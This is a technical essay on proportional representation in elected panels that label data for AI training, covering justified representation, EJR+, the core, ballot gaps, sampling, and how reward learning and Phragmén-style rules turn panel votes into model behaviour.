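| 7 to 20 | x₂ to x₁₀ |

The panel of x₁ to x₁₀ satisfies both EJR and EJR+. But the first six voters make up three quotas and have only one representative each. If they filled three seats themselves, they could elect x₁, y and z, and each would have two representatives.

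Core stability rules out every panel that is open to this kind of complaint. A panel $W$ is in the *core* if there is no group of voters $S$ and set of candidates $T$ such that $|S| \ge |T|\,n/k$ and every member of $S$ approves more people in $T$ than in $W$. This is more demanding than EJR, which considers only alternatives that the whole group approves. The core considers any alternative with no more seats than the group's size entitles it to, even if voters in the group approve different people in it.

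Aziz and colleagues could not determine whether every election has a panel in the core, and the question stayed open for about a decade. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that every election does. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, and a formal version passed the Lean proof checker. Their method uses imaginary payments to certify that a panel is in the core. With 100 stakeholders and five seats, the payments have to meet these conditions:

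- Each stakeholder has a budget of 1, which they divide between the panel members they approve and a reserve.
- Nobody pays any panel member more than they keep in reserve.
- No panel member receives more than 20 (the quota) in total.
- For each candidate off the panel, the supporters' reserves add up to less than 20.

To see why this is enough, suppose a group $S$ prefers some other set $T$. We charge each person in $S$ their original payment for each panel member in $T$ they approve, and their whole reserve for each newcomer (a member of $T$ not on the panel) they approve. Everyone in $S$ approves more people in $T$ than on the panel, so each would gain at least one more approved member than they would lose. A person's reserve is at least as large as any of their payments, so their charges total at least their full budget of 1, and the group's charges total at least $|S|$. But each candidate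 in $T$ collects at most 20, and each newcomer less than 20, so $|S| < 20\,|T|$ and the group is too small to claim $|T|$ seats.

In the three-camp example, a panel with two members from A, two from B and one from C passes if everyone splits their budget equally among their representatives and their reserve. People in camp A each keep a third of their budget, for a total reserve of 16.7. A panel with only one member from A cannot pass. That member can receive at most 20 of camp A's total budget of 50, so the supporters of each excluded A candidate have at least 30 left in reserve.

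### What even the core leaves open

The payments also show why stronger conditions of this kind do not help the other groups described above. People with no representative keep their whole budget of 1. If camp C's support is scattered, each of its candidates has four supporters, who hold 4 in total. If the camp has only 19 members, they hold 19. If one of its 20 members also approves a panel member from camp A, that person can pay out half a unit, which leaves 19.5. All of these totals are below 20, and in each case a panel with three members from A, two from B and none from C is in the core. The panel that represents only five of the 100 people is also in the core.

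Scattered support is partly a problem with the ballot format, and ranked ballots can help. The philosopher Michael Dummett's *proportionality for solid coalitions*, which Brill and Peters discuss, protects voters who rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, in whatever order. If all 20 members of camp C put its five candidates in their top five places, the camp is owed a seat even if its members disagree about which candidate is best.

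This protection is fragile. If one member of the camp ranks first an A candidate whom the others dislike, the coalition shrinks to 19 and loses it. Brill and Peters therefore propose treating each voter's top $r$ choices as an approval ballot and requiring PJR+ for every value of $r$. With $r=5$, all 20 people still have four C candidates in common, so a panel that includes nobody from any of their top fives would fail PJR+. However, voters need to know more about the candidates to rank them than to approve them, and a group of 19 would still have no claim to representation.

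### Finding a panel and checking one

A developer needs a way to find a panel that meets its chosen condition, and outsiders need a way to check that it does. For every condition in the table, such a panel always exists and there is a fast way to find one.

| Condition | Is there a known fast check for any panel? |
|---|---|
| JR | Yes |
| PJR and EJR | No, the problem is coNP-complete |
| PJR+ and EJR+ | Yes |
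| Core stability | No, the problem is coNP-complete |
| Core+ (a stricter form of core stability) | Yes |

CoNP-complete means, roughly, that no known method can confirm in reasonable time, for every large election, that a panel passes. Anyone who finds a group with a valid complaint can still prove it quickly. The difficulty hardly matters with fifteen candidates, because a computer can check EJR by going through all 4,943 sets of one to five candidates and counting, for each set, the people who approve all of it but have too few representatives. With hundreds of candidates and dozens of seats, there are too many sets to check this way.

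EJR+ is easier to check than the weaker EJR because each complaint involves a single excluded candidate. Checking a panel of five chosen from fifteen candidates takes 50 counts, one for each of the ten excluded candidates at each of five levels. Since EJR+ implies EJR, a developer that wants to prove its panel satisfies EJR can choose one that satisfies EJR+ and publish the counts. Core+ has a similar advantage over the core. Becker and colleagues show that a panel satisfies core+ exactly when payments like those above exist, so a developer can publish the payments as proof.

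PAV and the Method of Equal Shares both guarantee EJR+, as does a simpler procedure from Brill and Peters, the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule. It starts with the highest value of $\ell$ and works down, adding any candidate who has at least $\ell n/k$ supporters who each have fewer than $\ell$ representatives. In the three-camp example, it adds nobody until $\ell=2$, when it adds two candidates from camp A. At $\ell=1$ it adds one from B and one from C, leaving one seat free. Becker and colleagues report that for panels of up to eight members, at least one of PAV's winning panels is always in the core, so a developer choosing five people may not need the new rule.

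It can be hard to tell in advance whether a stronger condition would make a difference. In *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025) prove that deciding whether an election has a panel that satisfies JR but not EJR+ is NP-complete. Their experiments suggest that requiring EJR+ instead of JR matters much more in some elections than in others.

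### Is a deliberate minimum enough?

The best case for stopping at JR is that larger groups should not always get more seats. Chingoma and colleagues argue this for panels meant to represent the diversity of people's opinions. They consider JR the only condition from the research on proportionality that fits this aim, and they name AI alignment among the possible uses. They suggest that a diverse panel includes more people's views, and may increase trust among participants and reach better judgements. Their argument fits a panel that supplies evidence about harms, for which Coyne also prefers diversity to proportion. For that purpose, a panel with one member from A, three from B and one from C has a different defect, because the second and third members from B may add little that is new.

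JR is a weak guarantee even of diversity. Chingoma and colleagues describe an election with 24 voters and four seats in which one panel represents everyone and gives each cohesive group a member whom the whole group approves. A fifth candidate has fewer supporters than the quota of six, yet any panel that includes this candidate satisfies JR, whoever fills the other three seats. Chingoma and colleagues therefore strengthen JR in a new way, by asking for panel members who represent what is distinctive about each group.

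JR is harder to defend when the panel is supposed to have authority over everyone. Dong and Peters prove that any definition of proportionality must imply PJR+ if it gives parties their rounded-down share of seats and meets three mild requirements. The definition should be monotonic, and a proportional panel should stay proportional if losing candidates are deleted or if a voter narrows their ballot to people on the panel. JR meets all three, so it fails to imply PJR+ only because it does not give parties their rounded-down share. Someone who accepts that half the population should get at least two of five seats has to ask for more than JR.

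JR addresses only one thing people may mean by a fair panel, which is that every sizeable group should have someone on it. In the running example, it still allows up to 19 like-minded people to have nobody. EJR+ and the core go some way towards giving groups seats in proportion to their size. None of these conditions addresses whether everyone had an equal chance to serve, or how much influence a group has over the finished system.

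JR does leave a developer more freedom than EJR+. In the three-camp example, JR fixes three of the five seats and leaves two for other purposes, such as expertise or languages, while EJR+ leaves one. That freedom may be a good reason to choose JR, but convenience is not, because panels that satisfy EJR+ always exist and are easy to find and check. A developer who chooses JR for a panel with authority should be able to tell camp A what the developer gains from the seat that camp A would have had under EJR+.

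## Where would the approval ballots come from, and whom would they leave out?

Whether a panel satisfies JR or any of the stronger conditions, including core stability, depends on a list of voters, a list of candidates and a set of ballots. Some panel always satisfies JR, so a developer can find one even if the ballots omit half of the people affected.

### Who counts as a voter

Suppose the developer surveys the 100 stakeholders in English and reaches everyone in camps A and B but only five people in camp C. That gives 85 voters, so the quota for a five-member panel is 17. A panel of three A members and two B members leaves only five of these voters unrepresented, so it satisfies JR for the 85. It fails JR for all 100 stakeholders, where the quota is 20, because the 20 members of camp C approve the same candidate and have nobody on the panel.

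Uneven turnout has a similar effect. In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Kehne (2026) observes that when some people are more likely to vote than others, an election can aim at proportionality only for a population in which each person is weighted by their likelihood of voting. If members of camp C voted half as often as everyone else, they would cast about 10 of 90 ballots, short of the quota of 18.

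If others vote on behalf of small children and animals, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, someone has to decide how many ballots these proxies cast. If they add $x$ ballots to the original 100, the quota rises to $(100+x)/5$, so the proxies can claim a seat on their own only if $x$ is at least 25. The quota is then at least 25, too high for camp C's 20 members to claim a seat. If a single organisation filled in all 25 ballots identically, they would form a cohesive group and could secure a seat without anyone else's agreement. The number of ballots for children could at least be based on a census, but any number for animals is a judgement about how much they matter.

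### How many ballots a sample needs

A developer with millions of users would poll only a sample of them. Kehne asks how many randomly drawn ballots it takes to find a panel that very probably satisfies justified representation in the whole population.

The greedy procedure shows why the number of ballots needed can be large. With five seats, the procedure still works if each pick covers at least a sixth of the population, as with the Droop quota, instead of a fifth. Its estimates of each candidate's uncovered support can therefore be off by at most $1/5 - 1/6 = 1/30$, or about 3.3 percentage points. This margin shrinks roughly as $1/k^2$, and the number of ballots needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it grows roughly as $k^4$. Drawing a fresh sample for each of the $k$ picks raises the total to about $k^5 \log m$. Kehne's method needs about $k^4 \log m$ ballots, ignoring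 smaller factors, and also achieves EJR+. In the hardest elections, every method needs a number of ballots that grows at least as fast as $k^3$.

The Droop quota protects smaller groups but removes the margin that makes sampling possible. In an example adapted from Kehne, 37 stakeholders form five camps of six people and one of seven, each with its own candidate, and the panel has five seats. The Droop quota is 7, so only the largest camp is entitled to representation. If the developer collects 36 ballots and the missing one belongs to that camp, all six camps look the same size, and the developer cannot tell from them which candidate the panel may leave out. Kehne proves that no fixed sample size can guarantee Droop JR across all populations.

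Checking a panel from a sample is also harder than finding one. An excluded candidate's uncovered supporters might make up 19.99% of the population or 20%, and no sample size chosen in advance can always tell these apart. An auditor can still distinguish a panel for which every excluded candidate's uncovered supporters make up less than a sixth of the population from one for which some candidate's make up a fifth or more. By the usual normal approximation, this would take about 3,300 random ballots, with at most about a 5% chance of error.

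Real elections seem much easier than the worst case. Kehne drew samples of 10 to 250 ballots from five votes on local spending projects in Warsaw and Amsterdam, selected because they looked difficult. Proportional rules found qualifying panels with far fewer ballots than the theory requires. The hardest elections have an unusual structure, in which the population splits into about $k$ nearly equal camps that hardly overlap. All of these results assume random sampling. A larger sample doesn't help if the developer recruits only people who read English and will work for the pay offered.

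### Who can stand as a candidate

A group also needs a candidate whom all its members approve. Suppose the pool has five candidates from camp A, five from camp B and only one, c, from camp C. The panel has three members from A and two from B.

| Pool | Voters who approve the excluded candidate from camp C and nobody on the panel | Does the panel satisfy JR? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven candidates, including c | 20 | No |
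| Ten candidates, without c | No such candidate | Yes |

Once c is removed, the panel that failed before qualifies, although neither the panel nor the 100 stakeholders have changed. Camp C's members now approve nobody, so they can't form a cohesive group. The panel also satisfies EJR+ and is in the core, since these conditions too consider only the candidates in the pool.

This is the downside of Dong and Peters' requirement that a proportional panel stay proportional when losing candidates drop out. A developer who controls the pool can remove an inconvenient objection by removing the candidate it depends on. A simple safeguard is to publish how many stakeholders approve no candidate in the pool, which the JR test doesn't record. In this case the figure would be 20.

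This can happen without anyone manipulating the pool. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where researchers have found evaluators, so a pool starts with people who do this kind of work. Screening then narrows it. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a paper on language models as judges, researchers used 21 annotators who were fluent in English, had a bachelor's degree and a 99% approval rate on their earlier work, and had scored above 80% on a qualification test. The raters in *Who's asking?* (2024) had to pass an English exam. Such screening is sensible for the tasks in those studies, but in an election it would determine which groups have a candidate to vote for.

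Screening candidates for their opinions is worse. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's annotators for agreement with its own researchers. If a developer screened panel candidates the same way, the groups that disagree with the developer would be the most likely to lose their candidates. Letting stakeholders nominate candidates would help, as long as enough voters get to consider the nominees.

### Approving people directly

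The most straightforward ballots come from stakeholders who read about the candidates and mark the ones they would accept. These ballots record whom people accept as a representative, which is what JR is supposed to be about, but filling them in takes effort. *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data* (Huang, Kehne and Yang, 2026) cites New York City's 2023 primaries, where a third of voters ranked at most one candidate in contests with four or more.

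A blank next to a candidate's name can mean that the voter rejected the candidate or never considered them. On an ordinary approval ballot, both count as a no, which is one way that support becomes scattered. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two cases.

### Inferring approvals from shared answers

A developer could spare stakeholders the work of filling out approval ballots by asking them and the candidates the same sample questions. Each stakeholder would then count as approving every candidate whose answers matched theirs often enough. The developer would have to choose the required rate of agreement, and this choice can change which panels satisfy JR.

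Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions, and each camp in the running example has five equally large wings arranged in a ring, with one candidate from each wing. Stakeholders agree with their own wing's candidate on 19 questions, with the candidates of the two neighbouring wings on 17, and with their camp's other two candidates on 15. They agree with candidates from other camps on at most 10.

| Agreement required | Supporters of each A, B and C candidate | Three A, two B | Five A | One A, two B, two C | Two A, two B, one C |
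|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 50, 30, 20 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 17 of 20 | 30, 18, 12 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 19 of 20 | 10, 6, 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The stakeholders' opinions are the same in every row. At a threshold of 15 matching answers, the ballots are the same as in the original example and all three camps have a claim. At 17, camps B and C no longer have any candidate with 20 supporters, so a panel entirely from camp A passes. At 19, no candidate reaches the quota, so all 3,003 possible panels pass.

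Raising the threshold can also make JR harder to satisfy, because it removes approvals for people on the panel. With one A member on the panel and a threshold of 17, two neighbouring wings of camp A, 20 people in all, no longer approve that member but still share another candidate, so they gain a claim. At a threshold of zero, everyone approves everyone and every panel passes again, so JR can rule out panels only at intermediate thresholds.

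Chance also matters with so few questions. If a stakeholder would agree with a candidate on 85% of all possible questions, there is about a 35% chance that they will agree on fewer than 17 of 20 randomly chosen questions. A developer should at least fix the threshold before looking at the results. It would be better to look for a panel that passes at every threshold, as the one in the last column does. Using graded preferences instead of approvals would remove the need for a threshold.

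### Predicting approvals with a model

A model could also predict whom each stakeholder would approve. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (2024) treats approvals as probabilities, which might come from a voter's past choices. *Habermolt* (2026) is a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people, and in one version each representative ranks a whole pool of statements.

Turning probabilities into ballots again requires a rule. Suppose a model gives each of camp C's 20 members a 90% chance of approving the same candidate. Counting every probability above one half as an approval gives the candidate 20 supporters, enough for a claim. But if the predictions are accurate and independent, the chance that all 20 people actually approve is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Whether a group just at the quota has a claim can therefore depend on how the developer handles the model's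 uncertainty, which no stakeholder expressed.

Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, flipped each answer with a probability of 10% in 18 online discussions and 100 synthetic elections with eight seats. Coverage fell by only 3 to 5% on average, which is somewhat reassuring. However, these errors were independent across voters and candidates, so they tended to cancel out. A model's errors would probably be concentrated in groups it has little data about, and could remove most of a group's approvals at once.

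### When each voter sees only a few candidates

With hundreds of candidates, nobody will judge them all. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) studied this problem on Polis, an online platform where participants agree or disagree with one another's comments. Choosing a few comments to summarise the discussion is formally the same as electing a panel. In a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing rules, participants submitted 197 comments, but the average participant voted on only about 10.6 of them.

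One approach is to fix in advance which voters will see which candidates, but this can fail. In a small example, the panel has two seats, half of the voters approve only candidate 1, and the other half approve only candidates 2 and 3. Electing 2 and 3 would leave the first half without a representative, so candidate 1 has to be on the panel. But each of the three has the support of exactly half of the voters, so if no voter sees more than one of them, the ballots can't distinguish candidate 1 from the other two. If these three are hidden in a pool of $m$ candidates, the plan must show both members of a pair to the same voter for a substantial share of all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs.

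With more seats, the crucial pattern can involve larger combinations. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some panel sizes, a fixed plan needs at least on the order of $m^{11}$ voters, where $m$ is the number of candidates, to have a reasonable chance of satisfying JR. At that rate, doubling the number of candidates multiplies the number of voters needed by about 2,000.

Using earlier answers to choose what to show next is far more efficient. The adaptive method starts with an arbitrary panel and shows each new voter its members along with a few outsiders. It estimates how much each outsider would raise the PAV score, makes the most promising swap, and repeats until no outsider would add enough. With high probability, the result satisfies EJR, and therefore JR, after about $m k^6$ voters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Accepting a slightly weaker guarantee reduces this to about $m k^3$.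 However, early voters influence whom later voters get to consider, and candidates who join late may lose the guarantee because too few people see them. A nomination deadline would fix the second problem.

Halpern and colleagues tested an improved version on 13 Polis discussions, each with 87 to 1,000 voters who judged 20 comments apiece. It met a sufficient condition for EJR in 83% of cases, while ordinary approval voting met it in 62%, even with access to every vote. The researchers had to predict missing votes statistically, so some of the votes were simulated. They doubt that filling in ballots this way in a real election could provide guarantees like theirs. Judging a potential representative would take longer than judging a comment, and the method requires each voter to assess the whole current panel and at least one outsider.

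Huang and colleagues, who mention RLHF as one motivation, look for elections in which short ballots are enough. If voters fall into at most $s$ types with identical ballots, asking about roughly $m \log s$ sets of $s$ candidates is enough to recover the full ballots. In the three-camp example, nobody would need to judge more than three candidates at a time. If the candidates lie on a line, such as left to right, and every voter approves an unbroken stretch of them, asking about pairs is enough for EJR+.

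Their result for voters who approve at most $q$ candidates is weaker, since questions about pairs then guarantee a seat only to cohesive groups of at least $q/2$ quotas. Each stakeholder in the running example approves five candidates, so a group would need 2.5 quotas, or 50 people. Camp A would just qualify, but camps B and C would have no guarantee of a seat.

Good coverage from short ballots doesn't establish JR either. Lindeboom and colleagues reached 85 to 95% of the coverage possible with full information when each voter judged, on average, one set of 20 candidates. Coverage with full information was about 80% of voters, so the shortfall was roughly 4 to 12 percentage points. Kehne shows that JR follows if coverage is within $1/k^2$ of the maximum, which is about 1.6 points for eight seats. The shortfall was larger than that, though the panels may still have satisfied JR.

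### Judging a panel when ballots have gaps

A developer can check whether the missing approvals could change the verdict, without guessing what they are. Imber and colleagues say that a panel *possibly* satisfies JR if it does so for at least one way of filling the gaps, and *necessarily* satisfies it if it does so for every way. The number of ways may be enormous, but the developer needs to check only one carefully chosen way to answer each question.

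To test for possible JR, the developer assumes that voters approve any panel member they haven't judged, and that voters who still have no representative reject every outsider they haven't judged. To test for necessary JR, the developer assumes that voters reject unjudged panel members and approve unjudged outsiders. In both cases, the ordinary JR test then gives the answer. Imber and colleagues left open whether similar shortcuts exist for PJR and EJR.

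The method also applies when voters have ranked the candidates but nobody knows where each voter would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The worst case for a panel is that every voter draws the line just above their highest-ranked panel member, and so approves nobody on the panel. A panel is therefore guaranteed to satisfy JR exactly when, for every excluded candidate, fewer than $n/k$ voters rank that candidate above every panel member.

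When ballots are complete, at least one panel always satisfies JR, but when they are incomplete, there may be no panel that necessarily does. If every ballot is blank because nobody has judged anyone, all panels possibly satisfy JR and none necessarily does. When fewer judgments are missing, the two tests show how much more the developer needs to find out. Suppose everyone in camp C rejects all five panel members, three from camp A and two from camp B. Fifteen members of camp C approve the same C candidate, the other five haven't considered that candidate, and nobody approves any other C candidate. The candidate therefore has between 15 and 20 approvals, so the panel possibly but not necessarily satisfies JR. The developer has to ask only those five people. The panel passes if any of them rejects the candidate and fails if all five approve.

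## Does a seat on the panel give a group influence on the AI system?

Suppose the ballots are complete and honest, and the developer has seated a panel that satisfies justified representation. The five members judge the chatbot's responses and often disagree. The influence each camp gets from its seats then depends on how the developer turns those disagreements into training data.

### Three seats can win every vote

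The simplest method is to vote on each question and keep the majority's answer. The table assumes that the question divides the camps and that every member votes with their camp.

| Panel | Satisfies JR? | Satisfies EJR? | Who wins a majority vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, three B, one C | Yes | No | Camp B, always |
| Three A, one B, one C | Yes | Yes | Camp A, always |
| Two A, two B, one C | Yes | Yes | Any two camps that agree |

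EJR, the stronger condition, affects which camp can dominate the panel but doesn't prevent domination. It excludes the panel on which camp B, with 30% of the population, decides every question. But it permits a panel with three A members, on which half of the population wins every vote and the other half wins none.

On the panel with two A members, two B members and one C member, no camp can win alone, but influence still isn't proportional to seats. Any two camps can outvote the third, so camp C's one member has as much voting power as camp A's two. If each camp's answer to a yes-or-no question were an independent coin flip, every camp would be on the winning side 75% of the time. But real camps have allies, and if B and C usually agree against A, camp A usually loses, even though it has half of the stakeholders.

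### The voting rule inside reward learning

Fitting a reward model to individual comparisons has much the same effect as holding a vote. Halpern and colleagues explain which voting rule it resembles.

Given a prompt about a political controversy, the model could defend camp A's view, give a balanced summary or refuse to answer. On the panel with three A members, the A members rank the responses in that order. The other two members put the balanced summary first, refusal second and camp A's view last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with five people choosing between colours.

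| Response | Preferred to A's view | Preferred to the summary | Preferred to refusal | Average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's view | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| Balanced summary | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The average is the response's *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly chosen panel member prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. Under idealised conditions, the reward model ranks responses by Borda score, so the balanced summary gets the highest reward even though three of the five members prefer camp A's view.

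The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores $r$, changing any one response's score slightly brings no improvement, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

for every response $y$, where $z$ is a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the Borda score of $y$. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and it rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

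Many developers instead train only on the majority's choice in each comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Camp A's view wins both of its contests, so it now comes first. Three members with identical rankings always get their favourite under Copeland, while under Borda they can lose to a compromise that nobody ranks low.

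But the compromise needs a third option. When the panel compares only two responses, the side with three members wins under both rules. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains directly on pairwise preferences without reducing them to scores, doesn't change this. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that with two responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, both RLHF and NLHF give all the probability to the more popular response, however narrow its lead.

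### How training can enlarge a small lead

The penalty for drift matters a great deal here. In the ideal case, the trained model gives a response the probability

$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the panel splits three to two over a pair of responses that the original model was equally likely to give. The fitted rewards then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the majority's response 60% of the time, which matches the seats exactly. With $\beta = 5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 10$, 98%. Two members out of five keep a proportional influence only if the developer happens to train gently.

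With majority labels they have no influence at any setting, because the data look the same as if the panel had been unanimous.

### Where the idealised picture breaks down

The Borda result assumes that the developer knows what share of the panel prefers each response in every possible pair. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Neither assumption holds in practice, and this can change which response wins.

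The Borda score depends on which responses the developer samples. If more than 60% of the sampled responses were versions of camp A's view, with the rest divided equally between summaries and refusals, camp A's view would overtake the balanced summary even though no panel member had changed their mind. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe this as a natural weakness of reward learning. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a related example in which the ranking depends on which pairs the raters compared.

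Real reward models also use one set of parameters to score every response, so improving the fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better, so a unanimous panel is not guaranteed a model that follows its ranking.

Under other assumptions, the result is closer to majority rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that standard training follows pairwise majorities under mild conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition that only one evaluator judges each comparison. Where it holds, a bloc of three out of five should get its way more reliably than the Borda result suggests.

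Small groups lose out under either account. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "minority erasure" among the expected failures of Borda-like training, because averaging smooths away rare but important preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about the method, proving that reinforcement learning from human feedback can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, as long as the training data resemble the model's own earlier outputs. But average usefulness is a poor guide to how each group fares, since a response worth 3 to half of the population and 1 to the other half has the same average as one worth 2 to everybody.

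*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes that developers choose the voting rule deliberately, by using a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that matches it. That would at least let panel members know which rule applies to them. But Borda and Copeland both treat each prompt separately, so the same people can lose every time.

### Sharing decisions across prompts

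In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Dominik Peters gives the example of a panel in which 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the panel decides each prompt separately, the 60% win every time. Peters suggests treating the prompts as a series of decisions and tracking how often each rater is satisfied, so that about 40% of the decisions favour emojis.

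Phragmén's rule can do this by giving panel members a steady income, as it gives voters when electing a panel, and letting them buy decisions at a price of 1 each. The next decision goes to the side whose members first have 1 between them, and they spend all of it. Suppose the panel has three A members, the B and C members vote together against them, and everyone earns 1 an hour.

| Minute | Who can pay | Decisions won so far (A : B and C) |
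|---|---|---|
| 20 | The three A members | 1 : 0 |
| 30 | The B and C members | 1 : 1 |
| 40 | The three A members | 2 : 1 |
| 60 | Both sides, so each wins one of the next two | 3 : 2 |

After five decisions the pattern repeats, and each side keeps winning in proportion to its seats.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, prove guarantees of this kind for groups that nobody has identified in advance. If a share $a$ of the voters agree with one another in a share $b$ of the rounds, Phragmén's rule ensures that at least one of them approves the decision in at least a share $ab$ of all rounds, rounded down to a whole number of decisions. For example, if two of five panel members agree on half of 100 prompts, at least one of them approves the decision on at least 20 prompts. This guarantee is a version of PJR, and PAV meets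 the corresponding version of the stronger EJR. PAV requires all the preferences in advance, which a developer can provide by collecting every label before training begins.

Chandak and colleagues take their evidence from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should injure if it can't avoid a crash. They trained a separate model of preferences for each of 197 countries and let these models vote on 100 decisions. They also trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from each country, which resembles a reward model trained on a perfectly balanced panel. The combined model made the same choice as ordinary approval voting in 84% of decisions. The proportional rules satisfied countries much more equally. So balanced training data didn't produce balanced decisions, which supports the worry about seats quite directly. However, they picked dilemmas on which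 countries disagreed, because preferences were very similar on randomly chosen ones.

Proportional decisions may reduce overall satisfaction only slightly. In election data from 15 counties in California and Colorado, PAV distributed satisfaction more equally than the existing method, with almost no loss in the average.

### Seats still matter, unless the developer adds weights

Sharing decisions in proportion to seats doesn't correct a badly proportioned panel. If a panel has one member from camp A, three from camp B and one from camp C, and each camp defends a different answer, camp B would win 60% of the decisions although it makes up only 30% of the stakeholders, while camp A would win 20% although it makes up half.

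A developer who has the ballots could correct this by weighting the members, dividing each stakeholder's vote equally among the panel members they approve. The lone A member would then have a weight of 50, each B member 10 and the C member 20. If Phragmén's rule used these weights, the camps would win 50%, 30% and 20% of the decisions. JR would be enough, since each camp needs only one member to carry its weight. This scheme is an extension of the published results. Its drawback is that one person would speak for 50 on every question, including those on which people in camp A disagree with each other. Extra seats would still help show that disagreement.

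### Can proportionality survive training?

Peters leaves open whether proportional labels would lead to a proportional model. Suppose 40% of the labels favour emojis, but those prompts are otherwise no different from the rest. The reward model would learn only that responses without emojis win 60% of comparisons. If the developer then trained the chatbot strongly to maximise reward, it would almost never use emojis, just as if the panel had voted prompt by prompt. The labels would preserve the minority's share only if the reward model could learn which prompts belonged to the minority, or if the later training optimised only weakly for reward.

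The method also requires records of which rater gave which label, and enough prompts that more than one rater has labeled. Proportionality makes sense only for disagreements about values. If two of five panel members get a fact wrong, they aren't entitled to have the chatbot repeat their error 40% of the time.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) builds proportionality into the scoring rule. It assumes that each person scores items by giving fixed weights to the items' features, and that the developer has learned everyone's weights. The usual way to combine these weights is to average them. If 60% of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 40% want, the average weights always favor what the majority wants.

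Their alternative, the angular mean, treats each set of weights as a direction and minimises the average squared angle to everyone's direction. For the two opposed groups, it minimises

$$0.6\,\theta^2 + 0.4\,(180^\circ-\theta)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the majority's direction. The minimum is at 72°. For items spread evenly in all directions, two scoring rules agree on a share $1-\theta/180^\circ$ of all pairs, so the angular mean agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this assumption about items, every group agrees with the combined ranking on at least its own share of pairs in the long run.

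A direction 72° from one group and 108° from the other gives most of its weight to some feature that neither group cares about. Each group gets its share of agreement, but much of that agreement comes from decisions made for reasons that matter to neither group. This is less of a problem when the groups care about partly different things and the rule can give weight to what each values.

In tests on preferences about self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations, all the methods easily met the standard on the original data, because people's weights were similar. The methods' results differed when the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. On the kidney data, the worst-served person then got 0.3 times their fair share of agreement under averaging and 3.3 times under the angular mean. A panel elected to settle political controversies would presumably disagree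 more than people do about kidney transplants, but not every panel necessarily needs a special rule.

### Giving answers in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues apply proportionality to the probabilities of different answers. Their method doesn't need to know who made each comparison. It relies on the fact that people whose favourite response is $y$ prefer $y$ to every alternative, so their share can't exceed the lowest of $y$'s win rates:

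$$u(y) = \min_{z\neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The model then gives each response with a probability proportional to $u$. For the political prompt, $u$ is 0.6 for camp A's view, 0.4 for the balanced summary and 0 for refusal. The chatbot would defend camp A's view 60% of the time and give the summary 40% of the time, matching the members' first choices.

The match is less exact when first choices are more divided. Suppose the C member prefers refusal, then the summary, then camp A's view. The values become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2, so the probabilities are 50%, 33% and 17%. The shares of first choices are 60%, 20% and 20%. Every response gets at least 83% of its proportional share here, but the guarantee weakens when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues show that, with $M$ responses, no method based only on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ of that share.

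Making recommendations proportional also makes them less popular. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard training recommended films that beat a randomly chosen one 78% of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional method's recommendations won 60% of the time, and every group of people with the same favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share. Developers can adjust a setting to get results between those of the two methods.

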